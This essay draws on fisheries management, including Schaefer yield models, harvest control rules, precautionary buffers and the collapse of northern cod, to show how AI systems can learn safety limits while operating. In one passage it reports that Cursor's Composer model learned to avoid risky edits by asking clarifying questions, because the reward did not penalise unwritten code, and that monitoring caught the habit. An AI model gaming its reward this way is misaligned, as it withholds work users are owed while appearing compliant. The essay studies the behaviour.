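# Learning a safety limit while it can be exceeded: what fisheries management suggests for AI systems

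## What does it mean to learn a limit while acting under it?

A safety limit is the level of activity, or the state of a system, beyond which serious harm begins. Engineers can find some limits in advance. For example, they can load a sample beam until it breaks, then rate the rest of the batch well below that load. For other limits, there is no spare sample to test. A country has only one cod stock on a given fishing bank, so it learns how much fishing the stock can bear by fishing it. An AI system that adjusts its own behaviour during use is in much the same position if its makers could not determine in advance how far it can safely go.

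In both cases the actor gains by getting closer to the limit, whether the gain is more fish, a faster lap or fewer interruptions for a user. The actor cannot see the limit and has to rely on an indicator that is noisy and arrives late. Its data also come from its own actions, so it learns little about where the limit is if it stays far away, but may cross it if it moves closer to find out.

In *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993), Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued that nobody can run controlled, repeated experiments on an ocean, so managers have to find the best level of exploitation by trial and error. Meanwhile, natural changes in the fish stock hide the early effects of overfishing until the damage is "severe and often irreversible". They even suggested that no one achieves sustainable exploitation without overexploiting first. A small model helps in judging this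 strong claim.

### A fishery in one equation

A stock is a fish population that managers treat as one unit, and they measure its size as biomass, the total weight of the fish. An unfished stock below its natural ceiling grows because young fish and growing fish add more weight than is lost when fish die. This excess is the surplus, and a fishery can take it every year without shrinking the stock. A quota is a cap on the year's catch, usually meant to keep the catch within the surplus. But nobody can count the fish. They are harder to count than trees because they are hidden and they move, a point that a text from the American Fisheries Society credits to John Shepherd. Managers therefore work from catches, surveys and samples, all of which are biased in some way.

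The standard simple model comes from Schaefer (1954), in *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations*:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − C

Here B is the biomass in tonnes, t is time in years, and dB/dt is the rate at which the biomass changes. K is the carrying capacity, the biomass at which an unfished stock levels off because food, space and competition limit its growth. r is the intrinsic growth rate, the yearly rate at which a very small stock would grow. C is the catch in tonnes a year. The term rB(1 − B/K) is the surplus, which is small when there are few fish to breed and when the stock is near K.

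To hold the stock steady (dB/dt = 0), the catch must equal the surplus, so C = rB(1 − B/K). Plotted against B, this is a parabola that peaks where its slope, r(1 − 2B/K), is zero, at B = K/2. This biomass, BMSY, gives the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). Substituting it into the surplus gives MSY = r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4. Fishing mortality, F, is the catch divided by the biomass, so FMSY = (rK/4) ÷ (K/2) = r/2. *Production Models*, a chapter in a manual from the UN's food agency, FAO, reaches the same three values by maximising yield over F instead of B.

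For a stock with K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, BMSY is 500 tonnes, FMSY is 0.2, and MSY is 100 tonnes a year.

Yield changes little near the top of the parabola, which matters when deciding what to call a limit. Fished steadily at F = 0.18, a tenth below FMSY, this stock settles at 550 tonnes and yields 99 tonnes a year. At F = 0.22 it settles at 450 tonnes and yields the same amount. Hilborn's *A quick explanation of overfished fully fished and overfishing* reports that fleets have fished some populations above FMSY for centuries, and that the lost yield may be very little if the excess is slight. In the model, the stock disappears only when F reaches r, here 0.4. Where serious harm begins between FMSY, at 0.2, and that point is partly a human judgement.

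A fixed quota is riskier than a fixed rate, because the tonnage stays the same as the stock shrinks. Suppose managers of the untouched 1,000-tonne stock, not knowing r or K, choose between quotas of 90 and 110 tonnes a year. The stock can sustain the lower quota indefinitely, but the higher one eventually destroys it. Any fishing lowers an unfished stock, so the stock falls under either quota, and a falling index doesn't by itself show that the quota is too high. After five years, the model has 779 tonnes left under the quota of 90 and 720 under the quota of 110, which are too close to distinguish with a survey that can be off by a fifth in either direction. After twenty years the figures are 672 and 500, and after forty the stock under the higher quota is gone.

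This is why Tsikliras and Froese (2019) say in *Maximum Sustainable Yield* that nobody can determine a stock's MSY until fishing has gone well past the top of the parabola. Managers also don't know that the curve is a parabola. The Fox model, a common alternative, puts the peak at 37 per cent of K rather than Schaefer's 50, and data from a lightly fished stock do little to show which is right. But the claim depends on the data being noisy and the curve uncertain. Someone who knew that a stock followed Schaefer's equation, and could measure biomass exactly, could work out r and K from the first few years of light fishing. How much an actor has to risk to learn a limit therefore depends on how much it knew at the start.

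The problem persists. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) reports that, according to FAO's latest figures, 62.4 per cent of the world's stocks are sustainably fished and 37.6 per cent are overfished. The sustainably fished share has been falling for a long time.

### AI systems that learn in use

Developers usually finish training an AI model before anyone uses it. In online learning, the system learns from the results of its own actions while it is in use. Online learning takes quite different forms.

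The closest example of learning a physical limit is a robot tuning its own speed. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies in which machines adjusted their own control settings on real hardware. The robot runs a trial with one group of settings and gets a noisy score. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score for untried settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction, and uses the model to pick the next trial. In racing, the score can be lap time, as in *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025). This draws the search towards the limit, because faster settings score better until the car can no longer hold the track.

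A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, faces a different kind of limit, on which actions it may take without asking. Commercial products mostly handle this crudely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison of five of them by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and leaving the decision to a language model. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns the limit instead. A small classifier scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. A high score lets the action through silently, a middle score lets it through with a note, and a low score makes the agent stop and ask. Each decision by the developer updates the classifier, so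 the agent checks in less often about a utility file after five approvals there, and more often about an interface file after three refusals. Some rules stay fixed, such as never writing to the production configuration.

Hedwig has a feedback problem that a fishery manager would recognise. Its classifier learns from the developer's decisions, but an action that passes silently prompts no decision, so the classifier gets less of this evidence about the actions the agent has become most free to take. The harm can also appear late. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 engineers before building the system, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern.

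The third case is an assistant that its makers retrain on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer. The company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases it again, as often as every five hours. Feedback on a suggested edit arrives within an hour. The limit is what users will tolerate, and learning can move a system away from it as well as towards it. When Cursor trained its code-completion model in a similar way, the new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

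### Exploring without crossing

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, a constraint is a condition that must hold at every moment, whatever the reward for breaking it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) expresses a constraint as h(x) ≤ 0, where x is the state of the system and h is a function that is positive when the state is unsafe. For a car, h might be the speed minus the highest speed at which the tyres grip.

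Safe exploration means gathering information by acting while keeping every action within the constraint. It requires every half-trained version of the system to be safe, whereas ordinary safe learning requires this only of the finished system. The system must also be able to stay safe from its present state, since a car can be on the road but already going too fast for the bend ahead. Yang and colleagues therefore confine the learner to what they call a feasible zone, a set of states and actions from which it can always continue without ever breaking the constraint. All its data come from inside the zone. A better model of the world justifies a larger zone, which in turn provides data for a better model. If the zone is very small, the system is safe but cannot do any task inside it.

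A learner that must act under a limit while learning it needs some knowledge to begin with. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) illustrates why with a choice between two unknown actions, one unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad, where no method does better than guessing. All formal guarantees of safety avoid this problem by making an assumption, commonly that similar situations have similar outcomes.

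Another common assumption is that the system has a safe fallback, an action known to be acceptable that it can take when unsure. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent can always abstain and receive a reward of zero, or it can commit, which yields a reward of at most 1 but may cause a catastrophic loss. An agent that abstains loses only the gain it might have made, but it learns nothing because it never sees what committing would have brought.

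Real fallbacks are messier. Composer could ask the user a clarifying question, and it learned to do this to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Its editing would have dropped steeply if Jackson and colleagues had not noticed the habit through monitoring and changed the reward. In a fishery, the fallback is to cut the catch or stop fishing, but people's incomes depend on the catch. The National Research Council's *Sustaining Marine Fisheries* (1999) observes that where profits are thin, it is hard to give them up only because the stock might be overfished. However, cutting back does provide evidence about the stock's growth, because managers can see how the stock responds to lighter fishing. Ludwig and colleagues cite statistical arguments that no one can estimate the sustained yield without this evidence.

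That difference is a reason to treat the analogy between fisheries and AI systems with care. The analogy remains untested, and few sources draw it directly. Where the two fields meet, fisheries research tends to borrow from AI, as in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024). Lessons from fisheries also might not carry over. Cursor, for example, can try two versions of a model on different users in the same week, whereas fishery managers have one stock and often make one decision a year. The two problems share enough structure to make the fisheries record worth reading, but whether a particular rule applies to AI systems has to be argued case by case.

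### What happens after a crossing

How to learn a limit depends largely on whether the actor can recover from exceeding it. Some errors can be repaired at once. When a developer rejects a bad edit, or an operator halts a robot that has begun to shake, only one trial is lost. Trial and error is a sensible way to learn such limits, and excessive caution is the more likely source of waste. Liaw and Plaut point out that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions assumes every error is recoverable, which is why its algorithms can try everything.

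Other crossings can be reversed, but only slowly. FAO's guidelines on precaution, quoted by Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues in *Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management*, describe changes in fisheries as "only slowly reversible". In the example above, a stock fished down to 100 tonnes needs about five and a half years without any fishing to get back to 500. With fishing at half of FMSY it needs about eight and a half, and at FMSY itself it approaches 500 but never reaches it. The safe catch also shrinks. At 100 tonnes of biomass the surplus is 36 tonnes a year, so a quota that was right for the healthy stock would now be ruinous. Real stocks can recover even more slowly. Tsikliras and Froese list among the criticisms of the parabola that it overstates how well depleted stocks recover, and northern cod off Newfoundland stayed scarce for decades after its collapse. For a coding agent,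 the counterpart is a bug that passes review and has a month of other work built on it before anyone notices.

Some crossings cannot be undone. Ludwig and colleagues report that fishing has eliminated whole substocks of herring, cod, salmon and lake trout. A self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. In Schaefer's equation, the only point of no return is a biomass of zero. A real stock might have a higher one if its growth per fish weakens when fish are few, which biologists call depensation. *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance* found that most of the evidence was against depensation, but the data could not rule it out at very low stock sizes. Crossing a limit is useless as a way of learning when the crossing cannot be undone, because no later decision can benefit from what was learned.

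The same activity can produce all three kinds of crossing, and delay makes the crossing more serious. In the earlier example of the 110-tonne quota, if managers discover the mistake in year five, the stock is 720 tonnes and cutting the quota to 90 tonnes corrects the mistake with no lasting harm. If they discover it in year 38, the stock is down to about 157 tonnes and produces a surplus of 53 tonnes a year, so even halving the quota to 55 tonnes would not stop the decline.

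## How does a harvest rule turn an uncertain estimate into a catch limit?

In the example of the 110-tonne quota, a small cut in year five would have saved the stock, but no rule required the managers to make it. A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that managers must use to turn the latest estimate of the stock into a catch limit. The estimate comes from a stock assessment, a statistical model that scientists fit to catches, surveys and biological samples.

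Managers agree on the formula in advance because cutting the catch hurts particular people immediately, while the benefit is years away. Kvamsdal and colleagues compare these managers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the temptation came. They add that managers have revised their rules during crises, so the commitment can be broken.

### The precautionary approach

The Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995) is a treaty on stocks that migrate long distances or straddle the edge of national waters. It requires states to set reference points, which are numbers against which they judge a stock. A limit reference point marks the boundary of safe fishing, and a target reference point is what managers aim for. The risk of exceeding a limit must be "very low", but fishing may exceed a target in some years as long as it does not do so on average. States must also decide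 beforehand what they will do if a stock passes a reference point. They must take measures as the stock approaches that point and act "without delay" if it goes past.

Under the treaty, states must be more cautious when their information is poor, and may not use poor information as a reason to postpone action. If they have too little data to set a reference point, they can base a provisional one on a similar, better-known stock, but must then monitor the fishery more closely. A new fishery starts under cautious limits on catch and effort, which stay until there are enough data to assess how fishing affects the stock.

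This leaves open who must supply the evidence and how strong it must be. FAO's *Precautionary approach to capture fisheries* (1995) calls these the burden of proof and the standard of proof. Under its guidelines, nobody may assume that the effects of fishing are negligible, but fishing can go ahead before scientists have assessed all of them, provided that managers have authorised it and have at least interim controls in place. This is milder than treating an activity as harmful until someone proves otherwise, which is how people had often interpreted precaution. Taken literally, that interpretation would close every fishery, because all fishing has some effect on the environment. The standard of proof rises with the risk to the stock, and managers may also weigh the expected benefits. In a new fishery, a conservative cap stays until analysis of the data justifies raising it, so in practice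 the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to fish more.

Neither text gives a number for "very low" or for how much caution a given amount of uncertainty requires. The harvest control rule and its buffer supply those numbers.

### The hockey-stick rule

The simplest rules fix either the catch or the fishing mortality, F, whatever the state of the stock. Zahner (2023), in *Operational Harvest Control Rules and their Application to a Recovering Forage Fish*, reports that fisheries scientists often prefer a threshold rule for heavily fished stocks, and that managers use such rules widely in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia. On a graph of permitted F against biomass, a common version looks like a hockey stick, with a slope that bends into a flat line. It has two reference points, a limit (Blim) and a higher trigger (Btrigger):

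- At or above Btrigger, F = FMSY.
- Between the two, F = FMSY × (B − Blim) / (Btrigger − Blim).
- At or below Blim, F = 0.

Suppose the managers of the 1,000-tonne stock, which has an FMSY of 0.2 and a BMSY of 500 tonnes, set the limit at 200 tonnes and the trigger at 400. The quota is the permitted F multiplied by the estimated biomass.

| Estimated biomass (tonnes) | Permitted F | Quota (tonnes a year) | Surplus (tonnes a year) |
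|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.20 | 120 | 96 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 30 | 84 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 51 |

At 600 tonnes the quota is larger than the surplus, so the fleet fishes the stock down towards BMSY. At 300 tonnes the quota is well below the surplus, and the stock grows by about 54 tonnes in a year. Halving the biomass from 600 to 300 tonnes cuts the quota by three quarters, because the share of the stock that the fleet may take also halves.

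The herring fishery in Prince William Sound, Alaska, has a rule of this shape. According to Zahner, the rule allows no fishing below 19,958 tonnes of herring, the permitted harvest rate rises linearly from there up to 38,875 tonnes, and when the stock is larger than that, the catch is capped at 20 per cent of the biomass. The rule does not require fishing above the lower threshold, and Alaska's fisheries department has kept the fishery closed in several years when the stock was large enough to open it.

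The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the north-east Atlantic, uses a slope that reaches zero fishing at zero biomass instead of at Blim. Below the trigger, it multiplies FMSY by the ratio of spawning biomass (the weight of mature fish) to the trigger. In the example, if all the biomass is treated as spawning biomass, a stock of 300 tonnes would get a quota of 45 tonnes instead of 30. ICES judges separately whether a stock is so low that the fishery should close. For one depleted stock in 2026, the formula gave a catch of 17 tonnes, but ICES advised zero because, even without fishing, the stock had a 97 per cent chance of still being below Blim the following year.

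All of this assumes the estimate is correct. If the stock is really 300 tonnes but is assessed at 400, the rule allows full fishing and a quota of 80 tonnes. That nearly equals the surplus of 84 tonnes, so the stock barely recovers. Overestimating the biomass by a third makes the quota more than two and a half times what the rule would set for the true biomass, and this happens on the slope, where the stock is least able to withstand overfishing.

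### Deriving the buffer

A buffer is a gap that managers deliberately leave between the estimated limit and the level they permit. They can calculate its size from the uncertainty of the estimate and the highest chance they will accept of exceeding the limit.

Let L be the true limit and E the estimate of it. The usual assumption is that ln(L/E) follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Using logarithms makes the error a matter of ratios, so an estimate is as likely to be double the truth or more as to be half of it or less. Managers permit a level of m × E, where m is a multiplier below 1. This level is too high if mE > L, which is the same as ln(L/E) < ln m. The chance of that is Φ(ln m / σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Setting this chance equal to the accepted risk, P, and solving for m gives

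m = exp(zσ), where z = Φ⁻¹(P).

Here z is the normal quantile of P, the point below which a share P of the distribution lies. It is 0 for P = 0.5, about −0.126 for 0.45, −0.253 for 0.40 and −1.645 for 0.05. With σ = 0.36 and P = 0.40, m is exp(−0.253 × 0.36) = 0.913, a cut of 9 per cent. The table gives the cut for other values.

| σ | P = 0.45 | P = 0.40 | P = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 4% | 9% | 45% |
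| 0.50 | 6% | 12% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 22% | 81% |
| 2.0 | 22% | 40% | 96% |

If the 120-tonne quota in the earlier example is the estimated limit, then with σ = 0.36 the rule lowers it to about 110 tonnes at P = 0.40 and to 66 tonnes at P = 0.05. The choice of P also determines how much the quota shrinks as the estimate becomes more uncertain. At P = 0.5 there is no buffer, however bad the data, and at P = 0.45 even a very poor estimate reduces the catch by only about a fifth. A manager who wants poor information to have a large effect on the quota has to choose a P well below 0.5 and accept the lost yield.

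### How American managers choose σ and P

The main US fisheries law has required annual catch limits since it was revised in 2006, and federal guidelines say that these limits must account for scientific uncertainty. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) describes how the regional council for the west coast does this. The overfishing limit is the catch that would result from fishing at FMSY. The council multiplies this limit by the buffer to get the largest catch it may permit. P, which the Americans write P*, is the accepted chance that this catch exceeds the true overfishing limit. Scientists estimate σ, and the council chooses P as a matter of policy.

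Ralston and colleagues found that the margin of error reported in a stock assessment is too narrow to use for σ. For 17 west-coast species, it averaged 18 per cent of the estimated biomass. When they compared successive assessments of the same stock, the estimates for the same year varied by about 37 per cent (σ = 0.36). Pacific whiting is one of the best-studied stocks on that coast, yet 15 assessments put its 1985 spawning biomass at anything from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. The estimates for shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had shifted more than those for any other species, yet its latest assessment reported a margin of only 9 per cent, among the smallest. Assessments differ because analysts change the model's structure, the data they include and the values they assume for things like natural deaths. A single model run holds those choices fixed, so its margin of error leaves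 out the variation they cause.

Ralston and colleagues called 0.36 a lower bound, partly because it leaves out any error in FMSY. In 2019, the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* recommended raising the figure to 0.50 for the stocks with the best data, based on how far successive assessments disagreed about the overfishing limit itself. It kept the earlier practice of doubling the figure for stocks with moderate data and quadrupling it for those with poor data.

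On the east coast, the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council combines the buffer with the hockey stick by making P* depend on the stock's biomass. In its policy as of 2019, P* is zero, meaning no fishing, when biomass is at or below a tenth of BMSY. For a typical stock, it rises in a straight line to 0.40 at BMSY. At 55 per cent of BMSY, P* is 0.20. With σ = 0.50, that cuts the catch limit by 34 per cent, compared with 12 per cent at BMSY.

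### The same formula in Europe

ICES applies the buffer to the stock instead of the catch. It sets a precautionary biomass above the floor, Blim, using Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ), where σ is the uncertainty in the estimate of spawning biomass. If the assessment puts a stock exactly at Bpa, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is below Blim. For blue whiting, ICES (2024) uses a Blim of 1.5 million tonnes and a σ of 0.246, which gives a Bpa of 2.25 million tonnes. It also uses Bpa as the trigger, so a more uncertain assessment would move the bend in the hockey stick to a higher biomass.

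Without a buffer, a catch limit is as likely as not to leave the stock below Blim. Catching 124,324 tonnes of hake in 2026 would bring one stock down to its Blim of 61,563 tonnes, and ICES gives this option a 50 per cent chance of ending below the limit. Stopping at Bpa, the buffered level of 78,405 tonnes, would mean catching about 28,000 tonnes less.

The formula treats Blim as known, although it isn't. For whiting in the Celtic Sea and nearby waters, ICES (2025) sets Blim at 36,571 tonnes, the spawning biomass in 2008, because that is the lowest level from which the stock has recovered. Serious harm might begin only well below this level, but no recovery from a lower one has been observed. Blim therefore marks the limit of what experience has shown the stock can survive, much like the boundary of the feasible zone in safe exploration.

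European and American managers use the same mathematics but very different values of P, 0.05 in Europe and 0.40 or 0.45 in America. Much of the difference makes sense because European managers are guarding against a stock falling below Blim, where it may fail to replace itself, while American managers are guarding against a catch above the overfishing limit. Exceeding that limit slightly for one year does very little harm, as the flat top of the yield curve shows, and fleets often catch less than managers permit. Still, the Fish Stocks Agreement treats FMSY as a minimum standard for a limit, and a 40 per cent chance of exceeding a limit is hard to describe as "very low".

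### Old estimates and wider buffers

Assessments are expensive, and many stocks go years without a new one. Until 2019 the west-coast council applied the same buffer however old the assessment was. Wetzel and Hamel (2019), in *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments*, measured how quickly uncertainty grows as an assessment ages. For each of 21 assessment models of west-coast groundfish, they built a second version with a smaller stock, about as likely to be true as the low case in a standard assessment. Then they ran both versions forward for ten years, removing from each the catch that the original model would permit. That catch is too large for the smaller stock, so the gap between the two versions usually widens, and its size in each year gives a new σ for that year.

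The median σ rose from 0.36 to 0.60 over the ten years. It more than tripled for Dover sole but hardly changed for yelloweye rockfish. Wetzel and Hamel looked for a biological trait that would predict the increase across all species and found none. Their method probably understates the growth of uncertainty, because it calculates the number of young fish each year from a fixed curve and ignores random variation between good and bad spawning years.

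The council's scientists turned the result into a simple schedule, in which σ grows each year by 7.5 per cent of its starting value:

σ(t) = σ₀ × [1 + 0.075 × (t − 1)]

where t is the number of years since the assessment and σ₀ is the value for the first year. For a stock with good data and a P* of 0.40, the cut grows from 11.9 per cent in the first year to 19.1 per cent in the tenth. With moderate data it grows from 22.4 to 34.6 per cent. A new assessment resets the clock, which gives the fishing industry a reason to want one. An update that only adds recent catches does not, because the catches alone reveal little about how many fish are left.

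For Pacific sardine, the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2023) uses a much faster schedule, in which σ grows by 31 per cent of its starting value each year. Sardines are short-lived, so an estimate soon describes fish that are mostly dead. With the same starting σ of 0.50 and a P* of 0.40, a ten-year-old sardine assessment would lead to a cut of 38 per cent, twice the cut for groundfish.

### What the formula cannot cover

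The derivation assumed that errors in either direction are equally likely. If the estimates are biased, tending to err in one direction, the stated risk is wrong. Suppose a set of assessments runs 20 per cent too high on average, with σ = 0.36. A buffer meant to hold the chance of exceeding the limit to 40 per cent then gives a 60 per cent chance, and a buffer meant to hold it to 5 per cent gives a 13 per cent chance.

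Bias can arise without anyone intending it. Satterthwaite (2023), in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science*, argues that reviewers and managers scrutinize pessimistic assessments more than optimistic ones. He simulated two million assessments with no overall bias, then redid only those that had most underestimated the overfishing limit. This corrected errors that made quotas too low but not those that made them too high. When half the error came from choices specific to each assessment, redoing about a fifth of the assessments created more bias than the buffer at P* = 0.45 could counter. His simulated reviewers identified the worst underestimates perfectly, so the real effect is likely smaller, but the same buffer must also cover every other bias.

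Ralston and colleagues measured how far assessments disagree with one another, so their method cannot detect a mistaken assumption that all the assessments share. FAO's advice on assessments, reprinted in the National Academies' *Excerpts from the Food and Agriculture Organization Report Precautionary Approach to Fisheries*, lists possibilities for analysts to consider, including systematic under-reporting of catches, catch rates that do not track the number of fish, and population dynamics that lead to rapid collapse. None of these has an agreed probability that analysts could add to σ. The guidelines therefore also call for managers to test a whole plan before accepting it, by simulation where they have the resources.

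The sea can also change. In the waters west of Britain and around Ireland, ICES (2025) reports that fishing mortality has fallen over the past decade, yet more stocks have dropped below Blim, and many have produced fewer young fish in recent years. A rule can cut the catch in response, but it cannot restore the productivity that was assumed when the reference points were set. The CCIEA Team (2024), a group of ecosystem scientists on the US west coast, has proposed three ways to include evidence of such changes in the existing formula: a larger σ at the time of the assessment, a lower P*, or a faster yearly increase in the buffer. Experts would have to judge how large each adjustment should be.

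Managers can also set a quota above the one scientists advise, as they did in 2025 for both cod and haddock in the Barents Sea, according to Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025). The cod stock was already below Bpa and still declining. The institute expects both stocks to grow if managers follow the rules, but warns that further fishing above the advised quota would raise the risk of the cod stock falling below Blim.

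## Why did managed stocks collapse?

Northern cod collapsed even though the stock had quotas, regular scientific assessments and a target fishing rate that was cautious for its time. It lives off Labrador and north-east Newfoundland, where people have fished it since about 1481. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), the report of a panel set up to advise Canada's fisheries minister, states that catches averaged about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950, with no obvious drop in abundance.

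Trawlers ended this stability because they could fish the deep outer banks where cod gather to spawn. In 1968 the total catch passed 800,000 tonnes. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991) puts the foreign share at about 690,000 tonnes, with Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union taking the most. The international commission in charge at first regulated little except mesh size, on the theory that the stock would sustain itself if enough young fish escaped the nets. It added quotas in the early 1970s, but they were so high that the fleets could not fill them, even with a fishing mortality close to 1.0. By 1978 the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

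### The recovery under Canadian control

In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and cut foreign allocations. Managers adopted a target called F0.1, the fishing mortality at which a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much yield per young fish as it would in an unfished stock. For northern cod it was 0.20, or about a fifth of the exploitable biomass each year. Until 1983 managers aimed lower, at 0.16, to let the stock rebuild.

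The cod stock grew to about 2.5 times its mid-1970s low by 1984. Forecasts were optimistic, and Canada subsidised a national fleet. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) attributes the continued overfishing to that fleet. An optimistic forecast can do harm before anyone uses it to set a quota, because it can encourage a larger fleet, which makes every later cut more painful.

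Harris's panel concluded that true fishing mortality had been at least double the target since 1977. The stock grew anyway because earlier spawning seasons had produced many young fish. The growth stopped when the fish born in 1983 and 1984 reached the fishery. Those year classes were among the smallest in 28 years of estimates.

### How scientists overestimated the stock

For years well in the past, scientists could reconstruct the stock from catches. A cod that someone caught at age eight in 1985 must have been alive at age five in 1982, so the later catches, plus an allowance for natural deaths, give a fairly firm figure for 1982. The latest year has no later catches to count. Scientists have to supply a value for that year's fishing mortality, and the size of the stock follows from it. The share of the fish that a fleet catches in a year is

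F / (F + M) × (1 − e^−(F + M))

where M is natural mortality, the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing. With M at 0.2, a common assumption for cod, this share is 16 per cent if F is 0.20 and 33 per cent if F is 0.45. A catch of 1,000 fish therefore implies about 6,100 fish in the sea if F is 0.20, but only 3,000 if F is 0.45. The catch alone cannot settle which is right.

To choose a value of F, scientists compared the reconstruction with two indices of abundance, the catch rates of commercial trawlers and a research survey. The survey always indicated a smaller stock. The assessments usually settled on a figure midway between the two, because nobody could justify giving either index more weight. Scientists also used three statistical criteria for the best value of F, and in nearly every case each gave a different value. Baird and colleagues later judged the method too subjective.

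Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet was becoming more efficient. The 1986 survey then also gave a much higher estimate than before. Scientists knew the stock could not have grown that much in a year. But they already suspected that the 1984 and 1985 estimates were too low, because the water was unusually cold and those surveys had also found fewer flatfish, which fleets hardly fished. If those estimates were too low, the jump in 1986 was easier to believe.

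In 1987 the assessors estimated the stock at 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four and over, with a fishing mortality of 0.21, almost exactly on target. By 1990, with more data and a more objective fitting method, they put the 1986 biomass at about 60 per cent of the earlier figure. They had been right that the 1984 and 1985 surveys were too low, but they had mistakenly trusted the 1986 survey, which was far too high.

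### Quotas above the advice

Early in 1989, the revised estimate implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes at F0.1, less than half the previous quota, but Canada set the quota at 235,000 tonnes. On the new figures, a catch of that size would keep the biomass about level over the year. This left no buffer, so the stock would shrink if it was any smaller or less productive than estimated.

In February 1990, Harris's panel put fishing mortality at 0.45 or higher and called for cutting it to 0.30 or below immediately and to 0.20 as soon as possible. The panel found that scientists had become overconfident because of "false data signals", and that their strong commitment to the idea that the strategy was working may have kept them from listening to increasingly sceptical inshore fishermen. The panel still saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

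Even the F0.1 target of 0.20 may have been too high. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, count northern cod among the least productive of the major cod stocks. They suggest that a yearly harvest of about 10 per cent of the biomass is likely to be sustainable, which is roughly half of what F0.1 allowed. Actual fishing was at least double the F0.1 target.

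The government reduced the quota only gradually after the review, then closed the fishery in July 1992, expecting the moratorium to last two years. Over the next two years, it closed cod fisheries in all of Canada's eastern provinces. The northern cod continued to decline for a time, possibly because the moratorium did not cover the southern fishing grounds outside Canadian waters. The stock was still severely depleted in 1995, and its recovery took far longer than two years.

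### When catch rates stop following the stock

Using catch rates as an index assumes that they are proportional to the stock. If U is the catch per hour of trawling and B is the biomass, then U = qB, where q is the catchability, a constant. A more general form is

U = qB^β

When β is 1, a stock that falls to a fifth of its size gives a fifth of the catch per hour. When β is 0.5, the same decline reduces the catch rate only to 45 per cent of its former level, and when β is 0 the catch rate does not fall at all. Any β below 1 is called hyperstability, which means the catch rate stays relatively high as the stock falls. This can occur because fish crowd together and crews look for the crowds. If a trawler always fishes inside dense shoals, its catch rate reflects the density of those shoals and is a poor measure of how many are left.

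Northern cod became an extreme case. *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (Rose and Kulka, 1999) describes how about 450,000 tonnes of cod had packed into 7,000 square kilometres by the spring of 1990, or about 64 tonnes per square kilometre. Rose and colleagues put densities in the south at four times their 1980s levels. Catch rates rose while abundance fell fivefold, so catchability must have risen more than fivefold, and no β between 0 and 1 can describe an increase that large.

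In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) tested whether the use of catch rates caused the collapse by re-estimating the stock from research surveys alone. He found that using catch rates had added to the overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

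The order of events supports him on this point. The dense shoals of 1990 appeared after scientists had discovered the overestimate, so they cannot explain the 1987 assessment. Catch rates did contribute to that assessment, because the fleet was becoming more efficient, but so did a misleading 1986 research survey, which would have been a problem even if managers had ignored the catch rates. By 1989 the estimate was much better, yet the quota was still nearly twice what the target allowed. Hyperstability did make the last years more dangerous, because crews could keep filling their nets while few fish remained elsewhere.

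### Overfishing or cold water?

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the water off Newfoundland was close to the coldest on record. Cod grew more slowly and produced fewer surviving young, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, moved south. Researchers still disagree about how much these changes contributed to the collapse.

Part of the dispute is about whether the cod moved south. Hutchings and Myers argued in 1994 that the stock only appeared to shift, because fleets had fished out the northern groups first and then moved down the coast. Rose and colleagues reasoned that if the cod had moved, fish with northern characteristics should turn up in the south. Cod in cold water make proteins that stop ice from growing in their blood, and those caught in the south in the early 1990s could make as much of them as northern cod. The southern catch had also become as small for their age as northern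 cod and had as many vertebrae, which was more than normal for the south. The distribution had changed even in places and seasons with no fishery. This is good evidence that the cod moved, but it does not clear the fleets of blame. Rose and colleagues hold that decades of overfishing led to the decline, and that the shift then left the remaining fish more exposed to Canadian and foreign boats.

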